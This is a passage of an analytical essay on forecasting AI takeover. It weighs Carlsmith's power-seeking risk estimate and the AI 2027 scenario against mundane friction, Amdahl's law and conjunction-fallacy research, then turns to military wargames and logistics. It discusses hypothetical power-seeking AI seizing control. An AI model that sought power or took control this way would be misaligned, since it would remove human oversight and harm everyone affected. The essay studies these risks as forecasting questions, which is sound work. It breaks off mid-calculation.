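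Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he pointed out that someone who gives each of six steps about even odds, to sound reasonably uncertain, will end up near 1 in 64 whatever the subject. With three steps, the result is near 1 in 8. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with six, so the effect lowered it by eight points even though he was on guard against it.

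Soares also thought the argument could as easily be made about survival. Suppose that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Lifland similarly complained in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith asked how people might avoid a catastrophe, when the better question was how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

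Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to happen. Someone who predicts that you'll win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should have to multiply the probabilities. The skill is in splitting an argument into its natural steps, and Carlsmith thought three premises were close to the minimum. Soares's conclusion depends on how strictly his three conditions are needed, since humanity might survive without meeting all of them. Carlsmith conceded that the trillion-dollar damage and the full loss of human power might occur together more often than the original numbers implied.

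The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their median answers, which shows how much the method matters. This doesn't prove a fallacy, since the product of several medians needn't equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. But medians can't explain the gap in one person's answers, and Kokotajlo, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave an overall figure of 65% and premise probabilities that multiply to about 44%.

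Carlsmith's range seems more useful than the 5%. His estimate also shows how easy it is to count friction twice. Carlsmith noted that an AI seeking power may need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time, and the 40% for the fifth premise already reflects such limits. A critic who added "and the supply chain holds up" as a seventh premise, at 70%, would cut the total to 3.6%, partly by counting the same obstacles again.

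### When small delays add up

Most mundane frictions delay a step without stopping it. If ten steps have to happen one after another, their delays add up. Suppose each step has a one-in-five chance of running three months late. The expected total delay is six months, and the chance that all ten steps are on time is 11%.

Tasks that run in parallel cause a different problem, because the project has to wait for the last one to finish. Say a data centre needs a building, a power connection, cooling, chips and trained staff, and each is 80% likely to be ready on time. If these chances are independent, all five will be ready on time only 33% of the time. For an 80% chance of opening on schedule, each would need to be about 96% likely to be ready on time. When tasks follow one another, an early finish can make up for a late one, but chips that arrive two months early can't make up for a late power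 connection.

Planners deal with this by finding the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest date a project can finish. In an invented example, the building takes 16 months, the power connection 20 and the chips 9, all starting together, and installation then takes 3 months. The critical path runs through the power connection, so the centre opens after 23 months. Finishing the building in half the time would not make it open sooner. The chips could arrive 11 months late without delaying the opening, but each month's delay to the power connection would push it back a month.

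Suppose an AI then halves the time for the power connection, from 20 months to 10. The centre opens only 4 months earlier, because the building is now the slowest part. Critics of a scenario often find a real delay and add all of it to the final date, and optimists often subtract all of a real speedup. Both need to check whether the task is on the critical path and whether it stays there.

Queues make delays harder to predict because they lengthen sharply near full capacity. In the simplest textbook model, where applications arrive at random and take varying times to process, the average wait before processing starts is

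wait = processing time × load ÷ (1 − load),

where load is the share of capacity in use. If an office needs a week per permit on average, applicants wait one week when it is 50% busy, four weeks at 80%, and 19 weeks at 95%. Going from 80% to 95% takes only 19% more applications. Above 100%, the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts.

This can hurt defenders badly. If AI lets companies file more safety reports, an already busy regulator could fall months behind without becoming any less efficient. But queues can also shrink quickly. If AI doubled the speed of the office with the 19-week wait, the wait would fall to about three days. A scenario in which superintelligence clears a permit backlog almost overnight isn't absurd, provided the delay comes from a shortage of processing capacity rather than, say, a 90-day public comment period.

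### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing and describes what happens when only part of a job gets faster. Let the whole job take 1 unit of time, and let p be the share that speeds up by a factor of s. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the faster part now takes p ÷ s. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If 90% of the work goes 50 times faster and the other 10% goes at the same speed, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118 of the original time, which makes it about 8.5 times faster. Even if that 90% took no time, the job would go only 10 times faster.

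The same AI can speed up attackers much more than defenders. Suppose it does computer work 50 times faster. An attack that takes 98% of its time in computer work would go about 25 times faster. Passing a new safety rule would go only about twice as fast if hearings and votes take half the time and computer work takes the rest. These shares are invented, but the imbalance arises whenever steps that AI can't speed up take a larger share of the defenders' time than of the attackers'.

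The *AI 2027* team's forecast relies on AI speeding up research by factors that rise from 5 to 2,000. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025), snewman argued that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work. By Amdahl's law, AI must accelerate at least 99.6% of the work for a 250-fold speedup, and at least 99.95% for a 2,000-fold speedup. AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others.

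In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, snewman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. Any ten of them make up at least 1% of the work, so if AI hardly helps with ten, the whole can't go more than 100 times faster.

The scenario's supplement had already tried to answer this objection. Even if researchers spend half their time carrying out experiments and AI doesn't speed that up at all, progress could still more than double if AI chooses much better experiments. That's a fair point, because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, and a clever researcher can shorten the list. But snewman doubted that good choices could make up for every slow activity.

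A member of the scenario's team replied that "our analysis stands firm" and already accounts for the bottlenecks, but admitted to a lot of uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the team, explained more fully that the team defines each milestone by the AI's weakest relevant skill. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to beat people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the rest, so by definition no such task remains.

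That persuaded snewman. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and suggested instead that the milestones might take longer to reach. This looks right, because the definition only moves the slow tasks to an earlier part of the scenario, where AI has to master them with much less help from AI.

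The definition also doesn't remove the wait for computing power. A commenter on the original post thought this wait could matter a lot, but that better judgement might make each experiment more than 100 times as useful. The commenter guessed that the median employee of an AI company is 10 times worse at using computing power than the best one, so an AI that beat the best employee by two such factors of 10 would be 100 times better. That's possible, but it extrapolates far beyond any human researcher.

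Another reader asked snewman to imagine a company with OpenAI's computing power but only 300 mediocre researchers, who think 100 times more slowly. The reader argued that if this company would fall far behind, one with faster and better researchers should pull far ahead. Amdahl's law suggests it might not. If half the work is thinking and the other half is waiting, thinking 100 times more slowly makes the whole job take about 50 times longer, but thinking 100 times faster only about doubles the speed. The reader's argument is stronger for the quality of researchers than for their speed, since better ideas can eliminate some of the waiting.

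### What the forecasters changed in August 2026

The AI Futures Project has since found that its own model had left out an ordinary delay. A company that invents a better algorithm has to train a new AI with it before getting the full benefit. Until August 2026, the model didn't count this training time during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. The model now simulates the leading company's training runs, which makes the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely.

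One of the three forecasters also allowed for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, by setting a six-month minimum on takeoff in a quarter of the simulated futures. This modest correction would reduce a 20% share of takeoffs shorter than six months to about 15%. The same forecaster capped takeoff at ten, five or two years in many runs, because the model doesn't account for the chance that AI will speed up chip design and production. Lifland sped up takeoff for a similar reason. It's good practice to look for omissions that would speed up takeoff as well as ones that would slow it, though the sizes of these adjustments are guesses.

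The forecasters also clarified that their dates now assume everything goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed no such slowdowns.

Anyone who plans around a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown has to factor in the chance of one. Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance of some milestone by 2030, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce this to 20%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. It's less clear how to account for an electrical transformer that arrives a year late, because the delay is neither a deliberate slowdown nor a technical limit on AI.

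### Is the friction already in the trend?

One objection is that past trends already include ordinary friction, because AI companies made their progress despite late deliveries, broken servers and long meetings. Anyone who extends the trend and then allows extra time for the same troubles counts them twice. One commenter on snewman's post argued similarly that if projects always take longer than planned, this applies to both the human pace and the AI pace, and cancels out when one is divided by the other.

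The reply partly holds for the project's new way of predicting the Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The forecasters now give most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo puts coding uplift at 2 today and 20 at the milestone, and expects the amount above 1 to double every five months. That amount must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The uplift estimates rely partly on surveys of staff at AI companies, who face plenty of friction at work. Still, if each doubling took two months longer, the milestone would come about nine months later.

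The reply gets weaker once AI changes the pace of the work. If each new AI has so far taken 11 months of research and one month of waiting for something AI can't hurry, the trend includes that month as 8% of the total. If AI then makes the research 50 times faster, the research takes about a week, and the month of waiting becomes 82% of the total. The whole cycle speeds up less than tenfold. One of the forecasters had a similar worry about reliability. The trend already reflects how much untrustworthy AI has held uplift down, but if trustworthiness improves more slowly than raw ability, it could become the main bottleneck.

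Extending a trend can also overstate future friction. If half of a company's past delays came from slow paperwork that AI now finishes in an hour, the old trend would give too late a date for the milestone. There is hardly a trend to extend for the million robots a month in *AI 2027*, because nobody has run factories on that scale. Past output therefore can't reflect the delays that such production would bring.

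## Experiments on how detail affects judgements of probability and time

Adding a detail can make a story seem more probable, even though it can't raise the story's actual probability. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), and tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85% of them, though it cannot be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

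Training and expertise often failed to prevent the mistake. When doctoral students in decision science ranked eight statements about Linda, 85% made it. Statistics courses did help in a plainer version, where people rated only the two key statements. In that version, 36% of graduate students who had taken such courses got it wrong, compared with 82% of undergraduates who had not. Doctors made the same mistake in their own field. Most thought that a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both partial paralysis and shortness of breath than to have partial paralysis. Across five such problems, 91% of their answers broke the conjunction rule. When the researchers showed another group of doctors their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed.

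### The forecasters and the invasion of Poland

The test closest to scenario forecasting took place in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, while the other judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. Everyone chose from a scale of less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

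Tversky and Kahneman also asked the forecasters a question about oil and 245 students a question about a flood. The table shows the average answers as geometric means, so that a few very high answers don't dominate.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US-Soviet break in relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland, and a break in relations: 0.47% |
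| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and a 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The forecasters gave the longer scenario, which included an invasion of Poland, more than three times the probability of the shorter one. The inconsistency is larger than that ratio, because relations could also have broken down for other reasons. If an invasion accounted for half the risk of a break, anyone who believed the 0.47% estimate should have put the probability of a break from all causes at 0.94%, nearly seven times the other group's estimate.

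### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Part of the explanation is what Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness. People judge how well a description fits and give that as the probability. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but adding that she is a feminist makes the description fit her better. One group ranked the statements by how typical they were of Linda and another ranked them by probability, and the two orders were almost identical.

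People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and their median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, and their median was only 4.7, though every seven-letter "ing" word fits that description too. The two psychologists proposed a similar simulation heuristic for stories, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a sequence that leads to it.

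The third mechanism, supplying a cause, matters most for the Polish question. In one problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man and so could no longer help explain the heart attack.

A cause or motive seems to raise the judged probability most when it explains the event, is fairly likely on its own and isn't obvious. This may be why the effect was smaller for oil. People who hear that oil consumption has dropped by 30% will probably think of prices without help, but fewer would have thought of Poland. This suggests that the details most likely to raise a reader's estimate of an AI scenario are clever ones the reader wouldn't have thought of, such as a leaked memo that leads to an oversight committee.

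### Did people misunderstand the question?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, doubted that most people who chose the feminist bank teller had reasoned badly. In ordinary conversation, listeners assume that what they hear is relevant. But if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because the shorter statement is at least as probable as the longer one whoever she is. So people may reasonably think they are being asked which statement is more plausible or makes a more credible story.

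In one experiment, 18 students in Munich were given the Linda problem and asked to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. They gave 39 explanations, of which only 7 were mathematical. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule by judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical explanation.

They then asked other students how many of 200 women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. In one study, none of 20 students gave the larger number to the combination. In another, 3 of 23 did. But when students were asked for the probability that a randomly chosen one of the 200 women was a bank teller, and the probability that she was both, 16 of 24 rated the combination as more probable.

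In a similar earlier study, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks. The combination was given a higher figure by 65% of students. When the questions asked how many of 100 men instead, only 25% made this error, and the rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting helps people see that one group is part of another, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that it mainly removes the ambiguous word. Forecasters can use counts whichever explanation is right.

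Misreading can't explain all the errors, though. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 56% of people who could win $10 still preferred to bet on the feminist bank teller. Sides, Osherson and colleagues used statements that were clearly conjunctions in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, and found the error as common with bets as with the usual question about probability. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson designed their bets to discourage people from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", and still found frequent errors.

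Kahneman and Hertwig eventually ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. The disagreement had moved on to the word "and", which can join two groups ("we invited friends and colleagues") as well as pick out their overlap. Each participant judged only one of the key descriptions, as in the Polish question. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, reported a mixed outcome:

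- In the first experiment, people estimated that 25 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and that 40 were bank tellers and feminists. Hertwig's clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", gave 40 as well. A second character, the bohemian James, produced no such effect with "Republicans and artists".
- The second experiment removed an unrelated item, high school teachers, that people had judged alongside Linda. The effect then disappeared with the clearer wording (22 against 21), but not with a plain "and" (30).
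- The third put in five unrelated items and asked people to rank everything first. The effect came back with both wordings, this time for James too.

Kahneman guessed that people analyse a description when they see it by itself, but go by resemblance when they compare it with others. A larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), cast doubt on this. It had 1,032 participants and no unrelated items. People estimated that about 10 in 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, but that 19 or 20 were bank tellers and feminists, whichever wording they saw. For James there was again no effect.

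The error is real and doesn't depend on the ambiguity of "and", but only some stories produce it, so we can't assume that every added detail in a scenario raises its apparent probability. The problems in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* can't show how common the error is in everyday life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed them to provoke it.

The argument about the word "probability" is also weaker against the Istanbul result than against the Linda result, because the forecasters worked with probabilities for a living, chose from a scale of percentages, and had no character sketch that would be relevant only if the word meant something else.

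### What if the detail was informative?

The Polish experiment has a weakness of its own. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual broke the conjunction rule. The longer version may have supplied a cause that the other group hadn't considered. In that case the detail was useful, and the mistake lay in the 0.14% from people who had thought of too few ways for relations to collapse. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for this. They concluded that people overestimate outcomes that fit or come easily to mind, underestimate the rest, or both. (Neither event happened in 1983, but with odds this long that doesn't tell us which group was closer.)

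The same ambiguity applies to someone who finds *AI 2027* more convincing than the bare claim that AI might take over. Perhaps they hadn't thought of a way this could happen until they read the scenario. That seems a good reason to raise their estimate of an AI takeover by any route, but it's a bad reason to believe in the particular route with OpenBrain, the committee and the special economic zones, which has to be less probable than the general claim.

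A reader who knows about the bias still won't know how far to correct for it. Someone who has read only the long version can't recover the estimate they would have given for the short one. Even if they could, they wouldn't know which of the two estimates to change.

### Averaging when one should multiply

Better evidence of overestimation comes from tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students watch a computer draw solid and striped marbles from five boxes, each with its own mix. The students then estimated the probability of particular draws, and more accurate estimates improved their chance of a bonus.

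On average, the students' estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for a single box and 18 points too high for a combination, such as a solid marble from the red box and another from the green. After watching twice as many draws, the students were better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but they still overestimated the combinations by 17 points. About half of their answers for combinations broke the conjunction rule. In a second experiment, memory aids showing the probabilities of the single draws reduced the overestimation.

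Nilsson and colleagues think many people judge the chance of two events both happening by averaging their probabilities, with extra weight on the lower one, when they should multiply them. If the lower probability gets 80% of the weight, the average for a 50% event and an 80% event is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%, but the chance of both is only 40% if the events are independent.

Averaging would greatly overestimate the probability of a long scenario. For the earlier example of ten independent steps at 90% each, it would give 90% instead of 35%. Adding a dull but likely detail could also make an unlikely story seem more likely. Suppose a reader gives a catastrophe a 30% chance, and the author adds a procurement delay that is 90% likely whether or not the catastrophe happens. The chance of both is 27%, but the weighted average is 42%.

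That calculation extrapolates from one small study, mostly of psychology students, in which the events were independent. Averaging also can't explain every error, because an average is never higher than both of the numbers that went into it. In a problem about a college runner, 48% of students thought that a fast second half-mile together with a mile in under four minutes was more likely than either one separately. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that averaging may account for some errors, especially when people are given the separate probabilities as numbers.

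### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Psychologists have also asked people to imagine or explain a single outcome. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group thought the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win. Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave students a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. The students rated that event as more likely after explaining it, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

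The effect can reverse if the outcome is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) described an invented disease to students and asked them to imagine catching it. Students who read about concrete symptoms thought they were more likely to get it, while those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms thought they were less likely to.

This may lead readers to underestimate mundane friction. A line of robots leaving a factory is much easier to picture than an unopened application for a grid connection. A reader who struggles to imagine such a delay may conclude that it won't happen. The experiments didn't test delays, so this is only a guess.

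Scenario writers have done the most imagining. The *AI 2027* team's exercises and rewrites must have taught them a good deal about what could happen, but also gave them a lot of practice at picturing one kind of future.

### Tetlock's experts and the 158%

Scenario planners address this by imagining several futures, so that no single one dominates their thinking. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the idea on experts in politics and economics, as part of a long study of their predictions. He sorted the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and keep an open mind. Foxes generally predict better. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, hedgehogs even do worse in their own fields than outside them.

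In the scenario exercises, experts imagined different ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Beforehand, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, they judged each outcome more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average, according to Econlib (2006). The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

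Judgements worsened most among the foxes who specialised in the topic. They knew enough to imagine a convincing path to every outcome, such as Quebec leaving Canada and Alberta considering joining the United States, and were open-minded enough to take each path seriously. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios, which for once helped them. In his Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan concluded that it isn't hard to make people too open-minded.

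A total of 158% is at least easy to notice, and it can be partly corrected. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, so that 40% becomes about 25%. The Good Judgment Project later taught its forecasters to watch for this problem when they used scenarios. But the correction only works if someone has listed all the outcomes, including the dull ones, so a reader who has an estimate for only one scenario can't apply it. Rescaling also doesn't show which of the vivid futures was most overestimated.

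Tetlock's result suggests that reading five catastrophe scenarios instead of one is more likely to make an AI policy team believe in all five than to improve its calibration.

### Does scenario planning make people less sure of themselves?

Planners usually claim only that scenarios reduce overconfidence, not that they improve predictions. Experiments by Schoemaker (1993) offer some support for this, since people who worked with several scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities afterwards. Schoemaker's explanation was that one bias counters another. A detailed story seems more probable than it should, so people take seriously futures they would otherwise have ignored.

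That fits Tetlock's finding better than it first appears to, because an expert who gives too much credit to every unusual future will have both wider ranges and probabilities that add up to 158%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how narrow the expert's view was to begin with.

Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which experts judged long-range investments in freight transport. Using scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall, but after working through one, they judged an investment more favourably if it had proved useful in that scenario and less favourably if it hadn't. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer flexible options.

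This last study seems the most relevant to officials, since its participants were practitioners with a decision to make. It suggests that the content of a scenario matters more than the act of reading one. Readers whose scenarios all include a Taiwan crisis but no power shortages will probably want more chip factories at home, but they will have little reason to value a spare transformer.

### People underestimate how long their own work will take

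The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects have. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days but took about 56, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of 49 days, which was still about a week too short.

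When the researchers asked people to think aloud, they mostly described how they planned to do the work and hardly mentioned earlier projects. People who did remember missing deadlines tended to blame unusual circumstances. The bias largely went away when people had to connect their past experience to the current task, which is the idea behind reference class forecasting.

People who predicted when somebody else would finish were less optimistic. The bias should be strongest when an AI company schedules its own data centre or a government schedules its own safety rules. Most scenario writers describe other people's projects, so they may avoid the bias, unless they rely on dates the company has announced. Safety researchers who expect to solve a problem in six months are in much the same position as the students, because they are predicting their own work.

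Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) found that listing obstacles does little to reduce the optimism. When they asked people to write pessimistic scenarios for their own projects, the people considered the scenarios implausible and hardly changed their predictions.

Kruger and Evans (2004) had some people break a task, such as formatting a document or preparing food, into its components before estimating how long it would take. People who did this, which is called unpacking, gave longer and generally more realistic estimates than people who didn't, especially when the task had many parts.

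The two results may differ because people can hope to avoid an obstacle but not a necessary part of the task. The planner of a chip factory can hope that no machine arrives broken, but it's harder to hope that the machines won't need to be installed and tested. If so, a scenario's author would do better to treat inspection, training and repair as parts of building the factory, each with a duration, than as bad luck. That goes beyond what the experiments tested, since both used small personal tasks that people could finish in days or weeks.

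Uneven unpacking can also distort a scenario's timing. *AI 2027* breaks research into coding, experiments and analysis, and slows it down accordingly. It doesn't break down the work of keeping a million robots running, so a reader will probably allow too little time for it. A rescue plan that gives a page to the technical fix and one line to "governments sign a treaty" could likewise lead readers to underestimate how long the defenders need.

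### Obstacles can make a catastrophe more believable

One forecast might be that an AI takes control by 2030, and another that it does so by 2030 after a chip shortage and a slow procurement office have delayed it by a year. The second can't be more probable than the first, but many readers would probably find it more convincing because it sounds more like the world they know and suggests that the author has thought about what could go wrong.

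This is a problem for critics who want more friction in AI scenarios, because an author who takes their advice may produce a story that is more persuasive but less likely to come true. Adding obstacles helps only if the author lets them change the forecast, by moving the date or lowering the probability of a takeover by any route. Obstacles that are soon overcome and leave the forecast unchanged only add detail.

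The same effect can mislead the critics. "The robots will come ten years late because nobody can make enough precision gears" also attaches a non-obvious cause to an outcome. It may seem more probable than "the robots will come ten years late", even though that could happen for other reasons too.

However, vivid causes probably raise the judged probability of the catastrophe more than that of the friction. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make the success of a plan, which is a sequence of likely steps, seem more probable than an equally probable failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. Most mundane friction can also happen in many unlikely ways. As with the 3% events that Lifland described, no particular broken press, resignation or lost shipment is likely enough to include in a scenario. The same bias favours rescue plans, because a story in which governments coordinate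 a pause is also a sequence of likely-looking steps.

No published experiment seems to have tested these effects on AI scenarios. Researchers could easily do so by showing one group the bare claim that AI takes over by 2030, a second group the full story, and a third the story with delays added, then asking everyone for a probability. The results might differ from those for Linda or Poland because many readers already have firm opinions about AI, and those who think the idea absurd may find something else to reject in each new detail.

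## Wargames and crisis exercises that left out supply, and some that did not

Designers of military wargames have often left out fuel, spare parts and traffic. An opponent who is trying to wreck the plan should expose mistakes that a lone scenario writer misses, but players can only disrupt what the rules include.

### Why designers drop supply

*Integrating Agile Combat Support Within Title 10 Wargames* (Krievs, 2015) gives several reasons why the US Air Force's big campaign games ignored logistics. The games run on 24-hour cycles, which leaves too little time for a detailed supply model. Designers mainly want to see how commanders respond to an opponent, and they worry about overloading the commanders with data. Supply models also add cost and complexity, and for years the organisers didn't invite logisticians. As a result, the games treated ammunition as unlimited and assumed that a forward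 base could support any mission. Krievs suggested simulating engine failures, repair crews and fuel before the game, then giving commanders the results as limits on what they could do.

Short playing time can distort the fighting too. In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Marine Corps University played out such an invasion over four days. According to War on the Rocks' *The Wargame Before the War*, the Russian players wanted to start with a long campaign of air and missile strikes, but had to send in their ground forces early because playing time was running out. The game ended after about three days of simulated war, too soon to show food shortages that an army might face later.

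Players' tastes also matter, at least in commercial games. Rocky Mountain Navy's hobby blog post *#Wargame Wednesday* says that almost nobody wants to play a logistics game. One commercial game about a war in Central Europe has players skip the usual supply rules, on the grounds that the war is short and the depots are full.

Even games about logistics have this problem. Katherine Welch, who advises senior US defence leaders, drew on more than a hundred of them in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Welch found that games covering several kinds of warfare often simplify supply to keep play moving. Umpires judge missile strikes and command decisions in detail but treat supply as background, so the games tend to confirm what planners already assumed.

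Welch also separated two problems that games tend to treat as one. Logistics is contested when an enemy deliberately disrupts it, and congested when the ports, roads or repair shops can't handle the load. Most mundane friction is congestion. In the Taiwan game that members of Congress played, much of the supply trouble came from cyberattacks, so a player could conclude that supply lines work well until somebody attacks them.

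Designers can build a game around supply instead. Reese (2026), in *Wargaming for Improved Acquisition*, described one that the Marine Corps Logistics Command held in September 2025. It had three turns: preparing the region, moving into a crisis, and supporting a long war. The opening turn, before the shooting started, revealed the most about whether the Marines could keep fighting. It covered where to put supplies, repair depots and war reserves, and it showed that the existing reserves didn't match what the war would require. (Reese, who directs wargaming at a small company, declares a commercial interest.)

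*Using Wargames to Understand Sustainment in LSCO* (Deeter, 2024) describes a board game in which one side supplies its forces through a few large units and the other through many small ones. Neither system was always better. Players learned that they had to plan their supplies several moves ahead, which is hard to learn from a game where supplies always arrive.

### The Baltic capitals in 60 hours

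RAND's Baltic games are the best-known case where supply might have changed the result. Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, military officers, officials and RAND analysts repeatedly played out a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia, with about a week's warning for NATO. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016), Shlapak and Johnson reported that Russian forces reached Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours. The two analysts thought that about seven NATO brigades, three of them heavily armoured, might prevent such a quick defeat.

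Shlapak and Johnson were careful about delays on NATO's side. An American tank battalion would need at least a week to ten days to get its equipment out of storage in Germany, send it by rail across Poland and drive it to the front. They gave Russian supply much less attention. In the methods appendix, they mention sustainment (keeping forces supplied and in repair) only as one of several reasons for adjusting a unit's combat score. A lower score makes a battalion fight worse, but it doesn't represent the battalion running out of fuel on the way to Riga.

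The three objections that Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues (2016) heard most often, listed in *In Defense of a Wargame*, weren't about supply either. They were that Russia had no reason to attack a NATO member, that a stronger defence might provoke the war it was supposed to prevent, and that Russia was more likely to seize small pieces of territory. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming the Defense of the Baltics* (2016) quotes Mueller and colleagues as replying that the games were meant to develop and test concepts.

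A rough treatment of Russian trucks may be good enough for that purpose. But the games also had influence beyond the players. Regnier argues in an academic study of the Baltic game that wargames and the networks around them can create conditions that favour military deployment. Anyone who used the 60-hour figure to decide where to station troops needed to know whether the Russian trucks could keep up.

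### How far the trucks could go

In November 2021 Alex Vershinin, a US Army lieutenant colonel who had run experiments on military supply, tried to answer that question with what he called "beer math". His article, War on the Rocks' *Feeding the Bear* (2021), starts from the fact that the Russian army moves its supplies by rail as far as it can and then by truck. Suppose a truck takes an hour to load and an hour to unload, drives at 45 miles per hour, and makes deliveries for 12 hours a day. The rest of the day goes on maintenance, meals and sleep. Then

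round trip in hours = 2 + 2 × distance in miles ÷ 45.

| Distance from depot | Round trip | Trips per day | Deliveries compared with 45 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 miles | 4 hours | 3 | 100% |
| 90 miles | 6 hours | 2 | 67% |
| 180 miles | 10 hours | 1 | 33% |

Going by the distances in the RAND report, Tallinn is about 125 miles by road from the Russian border and Riga about 130 to 170. A truck could make only one trip a day to either city, so an army with just enough trucks to supply itself at 45 miles would get a third of what it needed.

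The loads are also large. A Russian field army usually has 56 to 90 rocket launchers, and the rockets to replace one launcher's volley fill a truck. By Vershinin's count, the brigade that supplies the army has 150 general cargo trucks. Replacing one volley from every launcher would take 37% to 60% of those trucks, not counting the ones needed for food, tank shells and medical supplies.

Trains could carry supplies, since the Baltic railways use the Russian gauge. But it takes one to three days to turn a captured station into a working depot, and NATO missiles could destroy the bridges on the way. Vershinin estimated that Russian forces could be supplied up to about 90 miles beyond the depots. He concluded that Russia had the combat power to take the Baltic states, but would have to stop for two or three days to resupply, which would give NATO's rapid reaction force time to arrive. In ACOUP's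 *Gap Week* (2021), a military historian agreed that the point was valid but wasn't sure about relying on it to defend the Baltics.

That caution seems right, because the exact limit depends on some shaky numbers. Martin, Barnett and McCarthy (2023), in *Russian Logistics and Sustainment Failures in the Ukraine Conflict*, redid the calculation in tons for an army of 20,500 soldiers:

- At 200 kilograms per soldier per day, the army needs 4,100 tons. Heavy artillery use adds about 250, for a total of 4,350.
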